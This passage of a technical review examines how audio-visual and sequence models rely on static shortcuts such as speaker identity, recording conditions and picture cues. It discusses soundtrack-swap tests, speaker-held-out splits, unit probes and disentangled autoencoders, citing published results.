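|---|---|---|---|
| Convert the voice to another speaker | Changes | Should stay | Stays |
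| Same speaker and words, new tone | Stays | Changes | Mostly stays |
| Soundtrack from another clip | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Mute | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Delay or advance the soundtrack | Stays | Stays | Changes |

If a sentiment network's score changes when another reviewer's soundtrack replaces the original, the network may have used the first reviewer's timbre, words or hesitation. The change shows that the network relies on the sound channel, a form of modality reliance, but doesn't show that it relies on static cues.

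Shifting the soundtrack by two seconds is a more specific test because it keeps the content and order of both channels and changes only their alignment. The shift would not affect the output of a model that used only static information.

### Shifted, muted and swapped soundtracks

*When Vision Speaks for Sound* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) applied three of these edits to videos of accidents, such as falls and skiing crashes. Accident videos are suitable because the picture suggests a particular sound at a particular moment. Gemini, GPT and Claude models helped locate each visible event, people checked when the sound occurred, and the researchers discarded clips in which the event or its sound was unclear.

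Each pair of columns gives accuracy on unedited clips and then on edited ones:

| Model | Timing, unedited | Shifted | Sound present, unedited | Muted | Sound matches, unedited | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9% | 46.5% | 100.0% | 13.4% | 93.6% | 18.3% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 83.8% | 13.7% | 100.0% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 4.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 35.9% | 26.8% | 66.2% | 4.2% | 88.7% | 19.9% |
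| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0% | 1.4% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 75.4% | 37.3% |
| Ming-Omni-2.0 | 54.2% | 20.1% | 95.7% | 54.9% | 90.1% | 15.5% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9% | 9.9% | 99.3% | 2.1% | 89.4% | 15.3% |

On muted clips, most models described sounds that would have fitted the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right about every clip with its sound intact but identified only 13.4% of muted clips as silent. Wen and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 the frames of a clip without audio and asked about timing. It answered that the sound of the impact lined up with the visible fall, and that any offset was probably under 0.2 seconds.

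The wording of the questions probably made the muted and swapped scores worse. For muted clips, the prompt was "Describe the audio you hear in this video", which implies that there is some. For swapped clips, the model was asked to describe what it saw and heard, but not whether the two matched, so it could describe both correctly without mentioning the mismatch. Another language model then classified the answers and was instructed to treat ambiguous ones as accepting the sound. None of this justifies a detailed description of a thud in a silent clip, but the 18.3% for swapped clips isn't necessarily the share in which Gemini heard the right sound.

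### How a fixed answer gets a perfect score

Qwen3-Omni got every unedited clip right in the timing test because it almost always answers "synchronised". It gave the same answer for 98% of the shifted clips. A test with only unedited clips could not have shown this, since "synchronised" is the right answer to all of them.

More generally, suppose a model ignores the clip and answers "synchronised" with probability $q$. Its accuracy is $q$ on unedited clips and at most $1-q$ on shifted ones, so the average of the two is at most

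$$\frac{q + (1 - q)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Qwen3-Omni's average accuracy is 50.7%. It scored 34.3% on a combined timing test, which is what its accuracies on unedited and edited clips would produce if a third of the clips were unedited.

A fair comparison looks at how much more often a model reports a problem in shifted clips than in unedited ones. MiMo-V2.5 called 26% of unedited clips and roughly a quarter of shifted clips out of sync, so it shows no sign of detecting the shifts. Gemini 3.1 Pro called 45% of unedited clips out of sync, and the figure for shifted clips seems to be about two thirds, because its 46.5% apparently leaves out a further fifth or so in which it reported a shift but got the direction wrong. It also did better on larger shifts, as expected of a model that uses timing.

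Wen and colleagues measure reliance on shortcuts as the average drop in accuracy from unedited to edited clips. Nemotron-3-Omni appears the least affected, with a drop of 46.6 points, but this is largely because its accuracy on the unedited clips was already low.

### Retraining on edited soundtracks

Wen and colleagues then used their edited clips to retrain Qwen3-Omni. They first trained it on correct answers about the clips, then on about 10,000 pairs of answers to make the better answer in each pair more likely. In one pair, the better answer places a fall at 5.0 seconds and its sound at 3.1 seconds, while the worse one describes them as synchronised. The training data also included ordinary video questions to keep the model from specialising too narrowly.

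Accuracy on the combined timing test rose from 34.3% to 83.1%. On a timing test made from different videos, it rose from 36.8% to 56.4%, so much of the improvement didn't carry over. Scores on four tests of general video understanding changed by no more than about three points. The second stage mattered mainly for preserving these general scores. Supervised training on a similar mixture had reached 76.1% on timing, but it cut the score on one general video test from 69.2% to 43.8%.

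Training the model to detect shifts hardly helped it detect muted and swapped clips. After a little extra training on those clips too, it was on average 28 points more accurate than the original model across the three edits. Wen and colleagues also report a better balance between detections and false alarms, especially for swaps, which suggests that the model had not merely learned to flag every clip, edited or not. It had apparently learned three fairly separate checks rather than a general tendency to use the audio.

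### Asking about each channel separately

MMA-Bench, the benchmark in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (Chen, Chakka and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of open-ended descriptions by asking the model to choose a label for the visible object and, separately, one for the sound. It has 658 clips in which one visible object makes the sound, plus a copy of each with the soundtrack of a different event. Both questions have a clear answer even when a clip shows a church bell and plays a dog's bark.

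| Model | Picture question, original | Picture question, swapped | Sound question, original | Sound question, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 95.3% | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 92.9% | 83.7% | 57.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% | 58.7% | 46.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, retrained | 94.7% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 79.8% |

The wrong sound barely affected Gemini's answers about the picture, but the wrong picture more than halved its accuracy on the sound. With the sound removed, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B chose the expected sound for 54.4% of clips, more than it did with the sound included. (That figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 46.6%.) A false written caption lowered the same model's accuracy more than a swapped soundtrack did, to 37.8% on the picture and 12.0% on the sound.

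To retrain the model, Chen and colleagues made ten mismatched copies of each of 1,207 training clips and taught it to answer from the channel the question asked about. The model learned which channel to use, and then chose the expected sound for only 16.2% of silent clips, but it didn't learn to compare the two channels. On a different benchmark, its accuracy at judging whether sound and picture match stayed at 49.6%.

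These results show strong reliance on the picture, but MMA-Bench doesn't separate static appearance from motion. A church bell, for example, is recognisable from one frame and often from its motion too. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* also exchanges streams without separating the two. It additionally estimates how much information an answer draws from video alone, from sound alone, or only from both together. For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, on questions meant to require both, the estimates were 1.42 for video alone, 0.65 for sound alone and 0.32 for the combination.

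The value for the combination could be low partly because the method averages each channel over time before making the estimate, which discards much of the timing that links sound to picture.

Swapping the sound can reduce accuracy more than swapping the video. *Stochastic Parrots or True Virtuosos?* (Jensen, Hurum and Christodoulou, 2026) tested a smaller model trained to answer questions about musical performances. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 61% with the wrong video and to 51% with the wrong sound. Removing the sound reduced it only to 56%, so the wrong sound misled the model as well as depriving it of evidence. With both wrong, the model scored 44%, close to the 48% it would get by always giving the most common answer to each type of question.

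A soundtrack swap could also test static reliance if researchers chose the replacement more carefully. For the film reviewer, they could first use the soundtrack of another clip by the same person, recorded in the same room, which would keep the timbre and background noise but change the words and prosody. They could then use a different reviewer's soundtrack with similar words and a similar tone. If the second swap changed the network's score much more than the first, the change of speaker or room would be the likely reason.

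## Tests on people and recordings not seen in training

Researchers can avoid the side effects of editing recordings by changing who appears in the test set instead. They compare a model's accuracy on people who appear in the training data with its accuracy on new people. The difference directly measures how much brittleness matters in practice, because developers usually want a model to work for people outside the training data. It is weaker evidence about what causes the brittleness, because new people have different voices and faces but also move, speak and express their feelings differently.

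### Recalling a speaker's usual label

Suppose ten film reviewers each contribute 20 clips. For five of the reviewers, 18 of the 20 clips are negative, and for the other five, 18 are positive. A researcher puts a random quarter of each reviewer's clips in the test set and trains a model on the rest.

A model that recognises each reviewer's voice and answers with that reviewer's usual label will be right about 90% of the time, whatever the reviewers say. A model that uses the words and prosody and is right 80% of the time for any reviewer will seem worse. If ten new reviewers replace the old ones in the test set, the first model's accuracy falls to about 50%, while the second's stays at 80%.

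More generally, let $w_j$ be speaker $j$'s share of the test clips, and $m_j$ the share of that speaker's clips that have their most common label. A model that only recalls usual labels then has an expected accuracy of

$$\sum_j w_j m_j.$$

A model that only recognizes each person and recalls their most common label would have an accuracy of 0.9 on the film reviewers. Its accuracy would be 1 in a medical dataset where each person is either ill or healthy throughout, and no better than guessing in a dataset where every speaker has every label equally often. Recall can therefore explain a high score in some datasets but not in others.

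### Speakers in emotion and sentiment datasets

*Benchmarking Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* compared the two kinds of test on MOSI and on IEMOCAP, a set of conversations between ten professional actors. The scores are macro F1, in percent:

| Input | IEMOCAP, known speakers | IEMOCAP, new speakers | MOSI, known speakers | MOSI, new speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 66.2 | 51.5 | 64.0 | 57.1 |
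| Video | 60.3 | 41.8 | 62.1 | 58.5 |
| Text | 67.9 | 65.1 | 78.0 | 75.2 |
| Sound and video | 73.9 | 52.2 | 66.7 | 62.4 |
| Text and sound | 78.2 | 70.8 | 76.6 | 75.7 |

On IEMOCAP, the models without text lost 15 to 22 points on new actors, while the text model lost less than 3. The larger drop is consistent with those models recognising actors by voice and face, but it would also occur if actors differ more in how they sound and look when angry than in the words they use.

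On MOSI, the model with all three inputs fell from 78.8 to 76.7, a surprisingly small drop given how strongly sentiment depends on the speaker in that dataset. A small drop is easier to interpret than a large one because it limits how much the model can have gained from knowing the speakers. However, these were small models from 2017, and newer networks may be better at recognising people.

Recent audits of other emotion datasets have found larger drops. In *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, Burenko and Vetrov (2026) retested six methods for combining sound and video on CREMA-D, a dataset of actors speaking phrases with particular emotions. Earlier papers had let the same actors appear in training and test data. On actors not seen in training, accuracy was 6.7 to 16.9 points lower. The methods' ranking did not change, but the gap between the best and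 the worst shrank from 17.5 points to 8.3, so about half of the best method's apparent advantage over the worst depended on familiar actors.

Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) report the largest drops in *Beyond Accuracy*, for which they retrained seven published models for recognising emotion in speech. On three acted datasets, the models lost between 6.9 and 63.1 points when tested on new speakers. Baah-Mensah and Owusu conclude that most of the published performance comes from recognising speakers, not emotions.

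Models that do worse on unseen actors may have learned how each training actor performs anger or sadness, which is information about emotion that doesn't transfer well to other people. Recognizing the actor wouldn't be enough for high accuracy, because every actor in these datasets performs every emotion. In RAVDESS, which has 24 actors and eight emotions, a model that used only the speaker's identity would be right about one time in eight.

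Some of the drop also comes from near-copies of training clips in the test set. The training recipes for four of the seven models created altered versions of each clip, for instance at a different pitch or speed, before dividing the data, so one version could end up in training and another in the test set. On the three acted datasets, these four models lost 29 to 63 points on new speakers, compared with 7 to 31 for the other three. The models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is rough.

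The 63-point drop was on SAVEE, which has only four speakers. One was held out for testing and another for validation, which left two for training.

*Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) found that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues in DailyDialog also appeared word for word in the training data. It found one such dialogue among the 280 in MELD's test set, and none in IEMOCAP or EmoryNLP. This check can't detect speakers who appear in both training and test data, so a model can still score better by recalling speakers in a dataset that passes.

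### Health data

Recalling people from training helps a model most when each person always has the same label. In *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?*, Yeh, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied DAIC-WOZ, a set of clinical interviews with 189 people, 56 of whom scored as depressed on a questionnaire. They tested every model on the same 714 segments of speech from 38 people. Both training sets contained 5,117 segments, but one included 714 segments from those same 38 people.

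A fine-tuned version of Wav2Vec 2.0, a pretrained speech encoder, reached 97.65% accuracy with the overlap and 58.74% without it. Since about 70% of the participants were not depressed, always answering "not depressed" would probably have scored higher than 58.74%.

The size of the training set can't explain this difference. But each person gave only one interview, so the overlapping segments also shared a microphone, a room and the person's mood that day. The model may have used cues from the interview as well as the voice. Yeh and colleagues describe the overlap as simulating repeated diagnosis, in which a clinic has earlier recordings of the patient. Diagnosis at a real second visit would be harder, because the recording would be new and the patient's condition might have changed.

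In *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) measured how well a classifier can do just by recognising people from its training data. They used phone recordings of the voices of 11 people with Parkinson's disease and 11 without it. They shuffled the diagnoses between people, keeping one label for all of each person's recordings, then trained a classifier on some recordings from each person and tested it on the rest. Shuffling removes the link between voice and disease, so the classifier can do well only by recognising people.

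Across 1,000 shuffles of the diagnoses, the classifier's AUC centred on 0.95. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. The classifier trained on the true diagnoses did no better than the typical one trained on shuffled diagnoses, so there was no evidence that it had learned anything about Parkinson's. In a finger-tapping task, the classifier trained on the true diagnoses did better than most of those trained on shuffled ones, so it had probably learned something about the disease as well as recalling individual people's diagnoses. Such recall became less effective when the dataset included more people.

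The test shows only that recall would have been enough, not that the original classifier used it. It also requires one label per person, so it would have to change for sentiment analysis, where a reviewer can like one film and dislike another.

Health researchers call a random split of the recordings "record-wise" and a split that puts all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set "subject-wise". Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, compared the two on phone sensor data from 30 people doing six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. The record-wise error was about 2% however many people they included, while the subject-wise error fell from 27% with two people to about 7% with all 30.

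Everyone did all six activities, so knowing who the person was didn't reveal the label. The classifier had presumably learned how particular people walk and climb stairs, which is dynamic information. Poor performance on new people can therefore come from dynamic factors as well as static ones. In this case, training on more people largely fixed the problem.

Saeb and colleagues also found that almost half of the studies they reviewed, all of which predicted clinical outcomes from phones or wearable sensors, used record-wise splits. According to Chaibub Neto and colleagues, some researchers defend this practice by arguing that in a varied group, holding out whole people can leave no one similar to the test person in the training data, which makes a method seem worse than it would be with enough data. This is a reasonable objection to attributing the whole gap to identity recall, but the record-wise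 score is still not a good estimate for new patients.

### Artists and albums

Music has the same problem because an artist often works in a single genre, as *Texture Selection for Automatic Music Genre Classification* (2019) points out. A genre classifier can then do well by recognising the artist.

*The GTZAN dataset* (2013) tested five classifiers on GTZAN, a widely used collection of 1,000 music excerpts in ten genres. Accuracy fell by 7 to 25 points when no artist appeared in both the training and test sets. Removing repeated recordings had little effect on most classifiers, so they can't explain the drop. One classifier, MAPsCAT, was significantly better than three of the other four under the usual split, but two much simpler classifiers matched it once artists were separated.

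The official splits of a later dataset, *FMA* (2016), keep each artist in one set. *ResMamba* (2026) still uses these splits and reports 65.75% accuracy on the medium-sized version of the dataset.

The sound of an album can mislead a network trained to name the artist. Nasrullah and Zhao (2019), in *Music Artist Classification with Convolutional Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a network on 20 artists with six albums each. Using three-second clips and a vote over each song, it reached an average F1 score of 0.937 on new songs from albums it had trained on, but 0.651 on songs from new albums. They call this the producer effect, because the network can recognise how an album was produced. Production probably doesn't account for the whole gap, since artists also change their style between albums and the album split left less music for training.

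Without the vote, lengthening the clips from one second to 30 raised the score by 0.12 on new albums and 0.04 on new songs from known albums. The network may have needed to hear more of how the music developed over time when it could not use the album's overall sound. But a longer clip also gives a better sample of the static sound, and with the vote, the advantage of longer clips on new albums mostly disappeared.

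Having the same artists in the training and test sets doesn't always raise accuracy much. In *Vocal Music under Phoneme-Conditional Analysis* (2026), a classifier identified a song's language with 86.7% accuracy when the two sets could share artists and 85.5% when they couldn't. Chance accuracy was 11.1%.

### Identity in face-forgery detection

A detector of forged faces can learn about identity even though its training labels are only "real" and "fake". A face swap mixes the features of two people, so the fake faces in a training set can differ slightly in identity from the real ones. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Implicit Identity Leakage* that detectors learn to treat some identities as real and others as fake, and then misjudge new faces.

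They trained five networks on FaceForensics++, a standard collection of real and forged videos. A simple classifier could then identify people from the networks' features to varying degrees, including people from two other datasets. To estimate how identity affected detection, they divided each face into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and calculated

$$I = \left[f(N) - f(\varnothing)\right] - \sum_{i \in N}\left[f(\{i\}) - f(\varnothing)\right],$$

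where $f(N)$ is the detector's output for the whole face, $f(\{i\})$ its output for square $i$ alone, and $f(\varnothing)$ its output for a blank image. $I$ is the part of the output that depends on the squares in combination. Used alone to detect fakes, it had an AUC between 0.82 and nearly 1 on FaceForensics++, but between 0.44 and 0.49 on another dataset, Celeb-DF.

Dong and colleagues attribute $I$ to identity because recognising a person takes several parts of the face. Other cues, such as lighting or a poor match between the face and its surroundings, also span many squares, so $I$ probably measures more than identity. An AUC just below 0.5 also suggests that a cue has stopped helping, more than that it badly misleads.

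Identity can also be useful evidence. In *SELFI*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) trained detectors only on features from a face-recognition network that had never been trained on forgeries. These features worked fairly well across the forgery methods DeepFakes and FaceSwap, with AUC falling from 0.85 to 0.75 in one example. A detector trained on a third method, Face2Face, scored 0.83 on that method but 0.52 on DeepFakes. Whether identity is a shortcut therefore depends on which forgeries the detector has to detect.

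### New recording conditions

A test on new people can still share the place, the equipment or the day with the training data. Uka, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *When Multi-Sensor Fusion Fails to Generalize*, show how much this can hide. They trained models to tell whether cattle were lying or standing, using movement sensors in collars, sensors in the rumen (part of the stomach) and readings from a weather station. The scores are macro F1:

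| Test data | Collar | Collar and rumen | Collar and weather | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random minutes, same animals | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| New group of animals, same year | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| One new animal at a time, same year | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| New animals, next year | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Using more sensors improved results within the same year, but the collar alone did best in the following year. Its lead over all the sensors together was small compared with the differences between animals, which had a standard deviation of about 0.2. Adding only the rumen sensor to the collar did clearer harm, reducing the F1 score for lying from 0.52 to 0.14.

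The weather hardly changes within a minute, so it is a static factor here. Holding out animals didn't make the weather unfamiliar, because other animals from the same herd, recorded on the same days, were still in the training data. If cattle tend to lie down together, a model could infer roughly what the herd was doing at that moment from a weather reading. That would help with a new animal on a familiar day but not a year later. In line with this, a classifier distinguished the two years almost perfectly using all the sensors (AUC 0.99), but much less well using movement alone (0.69).

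Part of the drop has other causes. Lying and standing were harder to tell apart in the second year's data to begin with. The last two rows also average the scores of individual animals, while the first two pool all observations, so comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows.

Testing on a different dataset changes more than the speakers. *Benchmarking Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* trained a model on MOSI's English reviews and tested it on Spanish ones. The model scored 52.4, compared with 67.9 for one trained on other Spanish speakers. The change of language could easily account for this gap.

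### Narrowing down the cause

An identity probe, trained to name the person from a network's representation, can help explain a drop in accuracy on people not seen in training. If even a good probe fails, the network is unlikely to be identifying people and predicting the labels they had in training. A successful probe shows that the representation contains identity information, though the network may not use it.

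In the depression study, a probe of frozen Wav2Vec 2.0 identified the correct speaker out of 38 about 96% of the time. The probe's accuracy was 91% for the fine-tuned version, but speaker overlap raised that version's accuracy in the depression task by 39 points, compared with 23 for the frozen one. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much a model benefits from speaker identity. The probe results also cast doubt on a suggestion by Baah-Mensah and Owusu, whose most robust model used the same encoder, that its representations might be largely independent of the speaker.

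Another check doesn't require editing clips or access to the network. Researchers can test known speakers on clips whose label is unusual for them, such as a positive review from someone who dislikes most films. In the invented example, the model that recalls labels gets every typical clip right and every unusual one wrong. Unfamiliar ways of speaking can't explain those errors, because the speakers are in the training data. The unusual clips might be harder, though, perhaps because a harsh critic gives only faint praise. To check this, researchers could test a second model, trained without those speakers, on the same clips.

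A more direct test of why a model does badly on new reviewers would be to replace the voice in a new reviewer's clip with the voices of training reviewers whose clips usually had opposite labels. If the score shifts toward the usual label for each voice, the model relies on identity. If the score stays the same, the new reviewers' different ways of expressing opinions are a more likely cause than their voices.

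## What networks encode inside

Some probes identify the speaker directly from a network's representation. Researchers have made similar measurements of static and dynamic information in general. These measurements can show where in a network information about time order is present or missing, but not whether the network uses it.

### Correlations in single units

*A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) measures static and dynamic information in the units of video networks. A unit is one channel of a layer, averaged over the clip. The paper uses two kinds of clip pairs. The clips in a static pair have the same visual style and contain the same frames in a different order. The clips in a dynamic pair show the same movement in two different styles, so their colours and textures differ.

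If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of unit $i$ for the two clips, its score is their correlation across many pairs:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a_i, b_i)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(a_i)\,\mathrm{Var}(b_i)}}.$$

A unit that detects white snow would have a high correlation on static pairs, because shuffling the frames leaves the snow in place, and a low one on dynamic pairs if restyling turns the snow green. Kowal and colleagues call a unit static if only its correlation on static pairs is above 0.5, dynamic if only its correlation on dynamic pairs is, joint if both are, and residual if neither is.

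Most of the action-recognition networks had mainly static and joint units. The main exceptions were networks that processed many closely spaced frames, such as SlowFast, which has a separate path for them. In transformers, dynamic information increased until about the middle layer, then levelled off or fell slightly. Most networks for outlining objects in video also encoded more static than dynamic information in their later layers.

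Some of what this method counts as dynamic is probably shape. C2D, which applies its convolutions to one frame at a time, had about as large a dynamic share as most networks that convolve over time. Kowal and colleagues conclude that those networks capture little complex movement. C2D can hardly register movement, so part of its score must come from something else that survives restyling, most likely the outlines of objects.

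### Is Diving48 about movement?

For a whole layer, the method combines the units' correlations into one static score $S_s$ and one dynamic score $S_d$. It then converts them to percentages, with identical clips as a third category that always scores 1:

$$\text{static share} = \frac{e^{S_s}}{e^{S_s} + e^{S_d} + e^{1}}.$$

The published formula adds up the correlations, but identical clips can score 1 only if the formula averages the correlations instead. With averages, a layer with a static correlation of 1 and a dynamic correlation of 0 would get a static share of 42% and a dynamic share of 16%. The shares are therefore not counts of units, so the table converts them back to correlations for the last layer of two networks in the extended study by Kowal and colleagues. SlowOnly receives 8 widely spaced frames, and FastOnly receives 32 closely spaced ones.

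| Network and training data | Static share | Dynamic share | Static correlation | Dynamic correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlowOnly, Kinetics-400 | 38.4% | 21.4% | 0.95 | 0.37 |
| SlowOnly, Diving48 | 34.0% | 23.1% | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| SlowOnly, Something-Something | 32.6% | 23.6% | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| FastOnly, Kinetics-400 | 30.9% | 27.3% | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| FastOnly, Diving48 | 27.3% | 23.8% | 0.42 | 0.28 |
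| FastOnly, Something-Something | 23.0% | 28.5% | 0.25 | 0.47 |

Diving48 was designed so that still images would not give away the type of dive. Kowal and colleagues conclude that it is less dynamic than people had believed, because networks trained on it have dynamic shares similar to those of networks trained on Kinetics. They recommend Something-Something instead, whose classes include moving an object from left to right and moving one from right to left.

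The correlations support this less clearly. In static correlation, which measures how little a unit responds to shuffling, Diving48 is closer to Something-Something than to Kinetics for both networks. The dynamic correlation hardly differs between datasets for SlowOnly, though Diving48 has the lowest value for FastOnly.

Retraining provides better evidence. When Kowal and colleagues trained and tested both networks on shuffled frames, accuracy held up well on Diving48 and Kinetics but fell more on Something-Something. In tests by Bai and colleagues, models that sampled one or two frames per second did very badly on Diving48, so the dataset may require many frames without depending much on their order.

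### From measuring units to changing them

The balance of static and dynamic information settled in the first half of training in all the networks studied, except for the segmentation network MATNet in one of its two training setups. Learning rates usually fall during training, so many properties would change less later anyway. Still, the result gives little reason to expect the shift towards dynamic cues that the simplest linear model would predict from longer training alone.

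Kowal and colleagues tested whether networks use these units by setting some of them to zero. On Something-Something, removing 70% of SlowFast's most dynamic units lowered accuracy by 5% more than removing the same share of its most static ones. In one layer of MATNet, removing 40% of the most static units reduced the score for outlining camouflaged animals to zero. Those animals are hard to see unless they move, so a network can rely on static units even for a task that depends on motion.

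StaticDropout uses the same measure to change what networks learn. Ordinary dropout switches off random units during training so that a network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. StaticDropout switches off static units more often. Every 30 training steps, it recalculates each unit's correlation $r_i$ by comparing clips with shuffled copies. It drops units with probabilities proportional to $e^{r_i}$, so a unit with a correlation of 1 is only about 2.7 times as likely to be dropped as a unit with a correlation of 0.

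SomethingElse, the second dataset in the table, is made from Something-Something so that each action involves different objects in testing than in training.

| Training | Something-Something accuracy | Dynamic units | SomethingElse accuracy | Dynamic units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 54.2% | 10.7% | 49.4% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary dropout | 54.6% | 18.2% | 49.8% | 17.5% |
| StaticDropout, 10% | 55.2% | 56.9% | 50.4% | 34.2% |
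| StaticDropout, 30% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 51.2% | 45.1% |
| StaticDropout, 50% | 54.0% | 80.0% | 50.1% | 51.4% |

The share of dynamic units rose a lot, but accuracy rose by at most 1.4 points over ordinary dropout. On SomethingElse, the gain came mostly from rare classes, and common ones did slightly worse. Counting dynamic units is a somewhat circular test, because the method uses the same correlation to select units. The retrained networks' lower accuracy on shuffled clips is more convincing evidence.

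### Time order inside video-language models

Studies of newer models have looked for the layer at which information about order disappears. *Tracing the Arrow of Time* (2026) trained probes on each layer of InternVideo2, a video encoder, to detect the direction of time. The middle layers contained this information. After the encoder was trained to align with language, its later layers lost much of this information, and the probes fell towards chance even in a version with 6 billion parameters. One plausible reason is that most captions can be matched to a video without knowing which way it is playing.

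Sethuraman and colleagues found a further loss inside the language model. A linear probe could detect the direction of time with 73.1% accuracy from the vision encoder but only 53.0% from the language model's last layer. They conclude that the late layers discard the signal. The two probes received differently arranged inputs, so the 20-point gap is hard to interpret, but the same kind of probe did work on the language model's early layers and failed on the late ones. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the information may also survive in a form that a linear probe can't read.

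Averages and differences of frame representations carry different information, as the equation for pooling over time predicts. *RESUME* (2026) tested this on features from SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL without training a probe. On 200 questions about static content, a score based on a summary of 16 frames that ignores their order was right 68.5% of the time. Three scores based on differences were right 19.5%, 26.5% and 29.0% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a random probe. *RESUME* describes all three as level with random, but chance alone would rarely produce 29% on 200 questions, so the differences probably retain a little static information.

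Even when a representation contains information about direction, a language model may have trouble using it. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) defines a way to measure this. It compares the representation $z$ of a clip with that of a transformed copy, such as the clip played backwards, after matching up their positions:

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}(z + z_T), \qquad d = \tfrac{1}{2}(z - z_T).$$

Here $c$ is the content the two versions share and $d$ is the change. If a feature is 5 for a door opening and 3 for the same clip in reverse, $c$ is 4 and $d$ is 1. A consistency score measures whether $d$ has the same direction in different videos. If opening raises the feature for doors but lowers it for boxes, the score is low, and no simple rule based on that feature will work for both.

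### Models with separate codes

Instead of searching for static and dynamic units, researchers can design a network to store the two kinds of information separately. Li and Mandt (2018), in *Disentangled Sequential Autoencoder*, did this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses an input into a short code and learns to rebuild the input from it. Their model has one static code $s$ for the whole clip and a dynamic code $d_t$ for each frame:

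$$p(x_{1:T}, s, d_{1:T}) = p(s)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(d_t \mid d_{<t})\, p(x_t \mid s, d_t).$$

The decoder rebuilds every frame $x_t$ from the same $s$ and that frame's own dynamic code $d_t$. The equation allows the dynamic codes to store a person's face again in every frame. To discourage this, Li and Mandt made the dynamic codes small, so most of the capacity for storing appearance was in $s$.

Separating static from dynamic codes worked well on short animations of cartoon characters. With the static code fixed and new dynamic codes sampled, a classifier assigned a different skin colour in 4.0% of comparisons and a different hairstyle in 0.06%. With the movement fixed and a new character sampled, it assigned a different action in 8.1%.

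The results for speech were less clear. Swapping static codes between a man's and a woman's recordings changed the pitch as intended and, in an informal listening test, kept the words. When Li and Mandt then tried to verify speakers from each code, the equal error rate was about 5% with the static code and 17% to 19% with the dynamic code. A code with no information about the speaker would give 50%, so the dynamic code still revealed quite a lot about who was speaking, although Li and Mandt took its higher error rate as a sign of successful separation.

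The segments were 200 milliseconds long, as in Hsu and colleagues' work, so a vowel can count as static. The verification test averages the codes over many segments, so it can't show whether each static code also contains part of a word.

*Sequential Disentanglement by Extracting Static Information From A Single Sequence Element* (Berman, Naiman and colleagues, 2024) attributes such leakage to encoders that can use the whole clip for both codes. Small dynamic codes reduce the leakage but can't hold complex movement. The paper's model takes the static code from the first frame alone and subtracts that frame's features from those of later frames before computing the dynamic codes. Its equal error rate for the dynamic code was 34.6% on the same speech collection, and *DiffSDA* later reached 46.7%.

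An empty dynamic code would also score 50%, so a rate near 50% doesn't prove that the code is good. *DiffSDA* used only four numbers per moment for this dataset. It can rebuild its input very accurately, but its decoder can also start from a noisy encoding of the original clip, so accurate reconstruction doesn't show that the two codes contain everything important.

Many of these models also assume that static and dynamic factors are independent, as *Contrastively Disentangled Sequential Variational Autoencoder* (C-DSVAE) states explicitly. This assumption is false for a dataset like MOSI, where sentiment depends on the speaker. A model that makes its static and dynamic codes independent on such data has to distort at least one of them, which could be a problem for two-stream sentiment systems. *DiffSDA* allows the codes to depend on each other, and its generated videos resembled real ones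 more closely than those of a version with independent codes.

### Scoring a code swap

A code swap tests whether the codes control what they are supposed to control. Gheisari and Genovesio (2025), in *DiViD*, used clips of eight people performing 27 actions, and followed these steps:

1. Encode clip 1 as $(s_1, d_1)$ and clip 2 as $(s_2, d_2)$.
2. Exchange the static codes to get $(s_2, d_1)$ and $(s_1, d_2)$.
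3. Decode both combinations into new clips.
4. Ask a pretrained classifier to name the person and the action in each.

The clip made from $(s_2, d_1)$ should show the second person performing the first person's action. This swap differs from pasting people onto new backgrounds because the model determines what counts as static.

| Model | Right person | Right action | Both right | Average leakage |
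|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berman and colleagues | 98.5% | 16.3% | 16.3% | 84.5% |
| SPYL | 40.6% | 45.5% | 16.8% | 99.5% |
| DiViD | 98.5% | 31.2% | 30.2% | 70.1% |

SPYL, a model from 2023, has the best score for actions. Gheisari and Genovesio show an example in which its output copies the clip that supplied the movement. A model that always did this would get nearly every action right without separating movement from identity, and only its identity score would be low. A model that ignored the dynamic code could score 100% on identity, so action and identity both have to be right in the same clip.

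SPYL can't have copied every clip, though. With random pairs, a model that copied every clip perfectly would match the right person in about one case in eight, far below 40.6%, and should score much higher than 45.5% on actions. The comparison also gave both older models DiViD's encoder and a similar decoder, so they might do better with their own settings.

DiViD has the best joint score, but it still failed to produce the right combination in about 70% of swaps, so Gheisari and Genovesio's phrase "true disentanglement" overstates the result.

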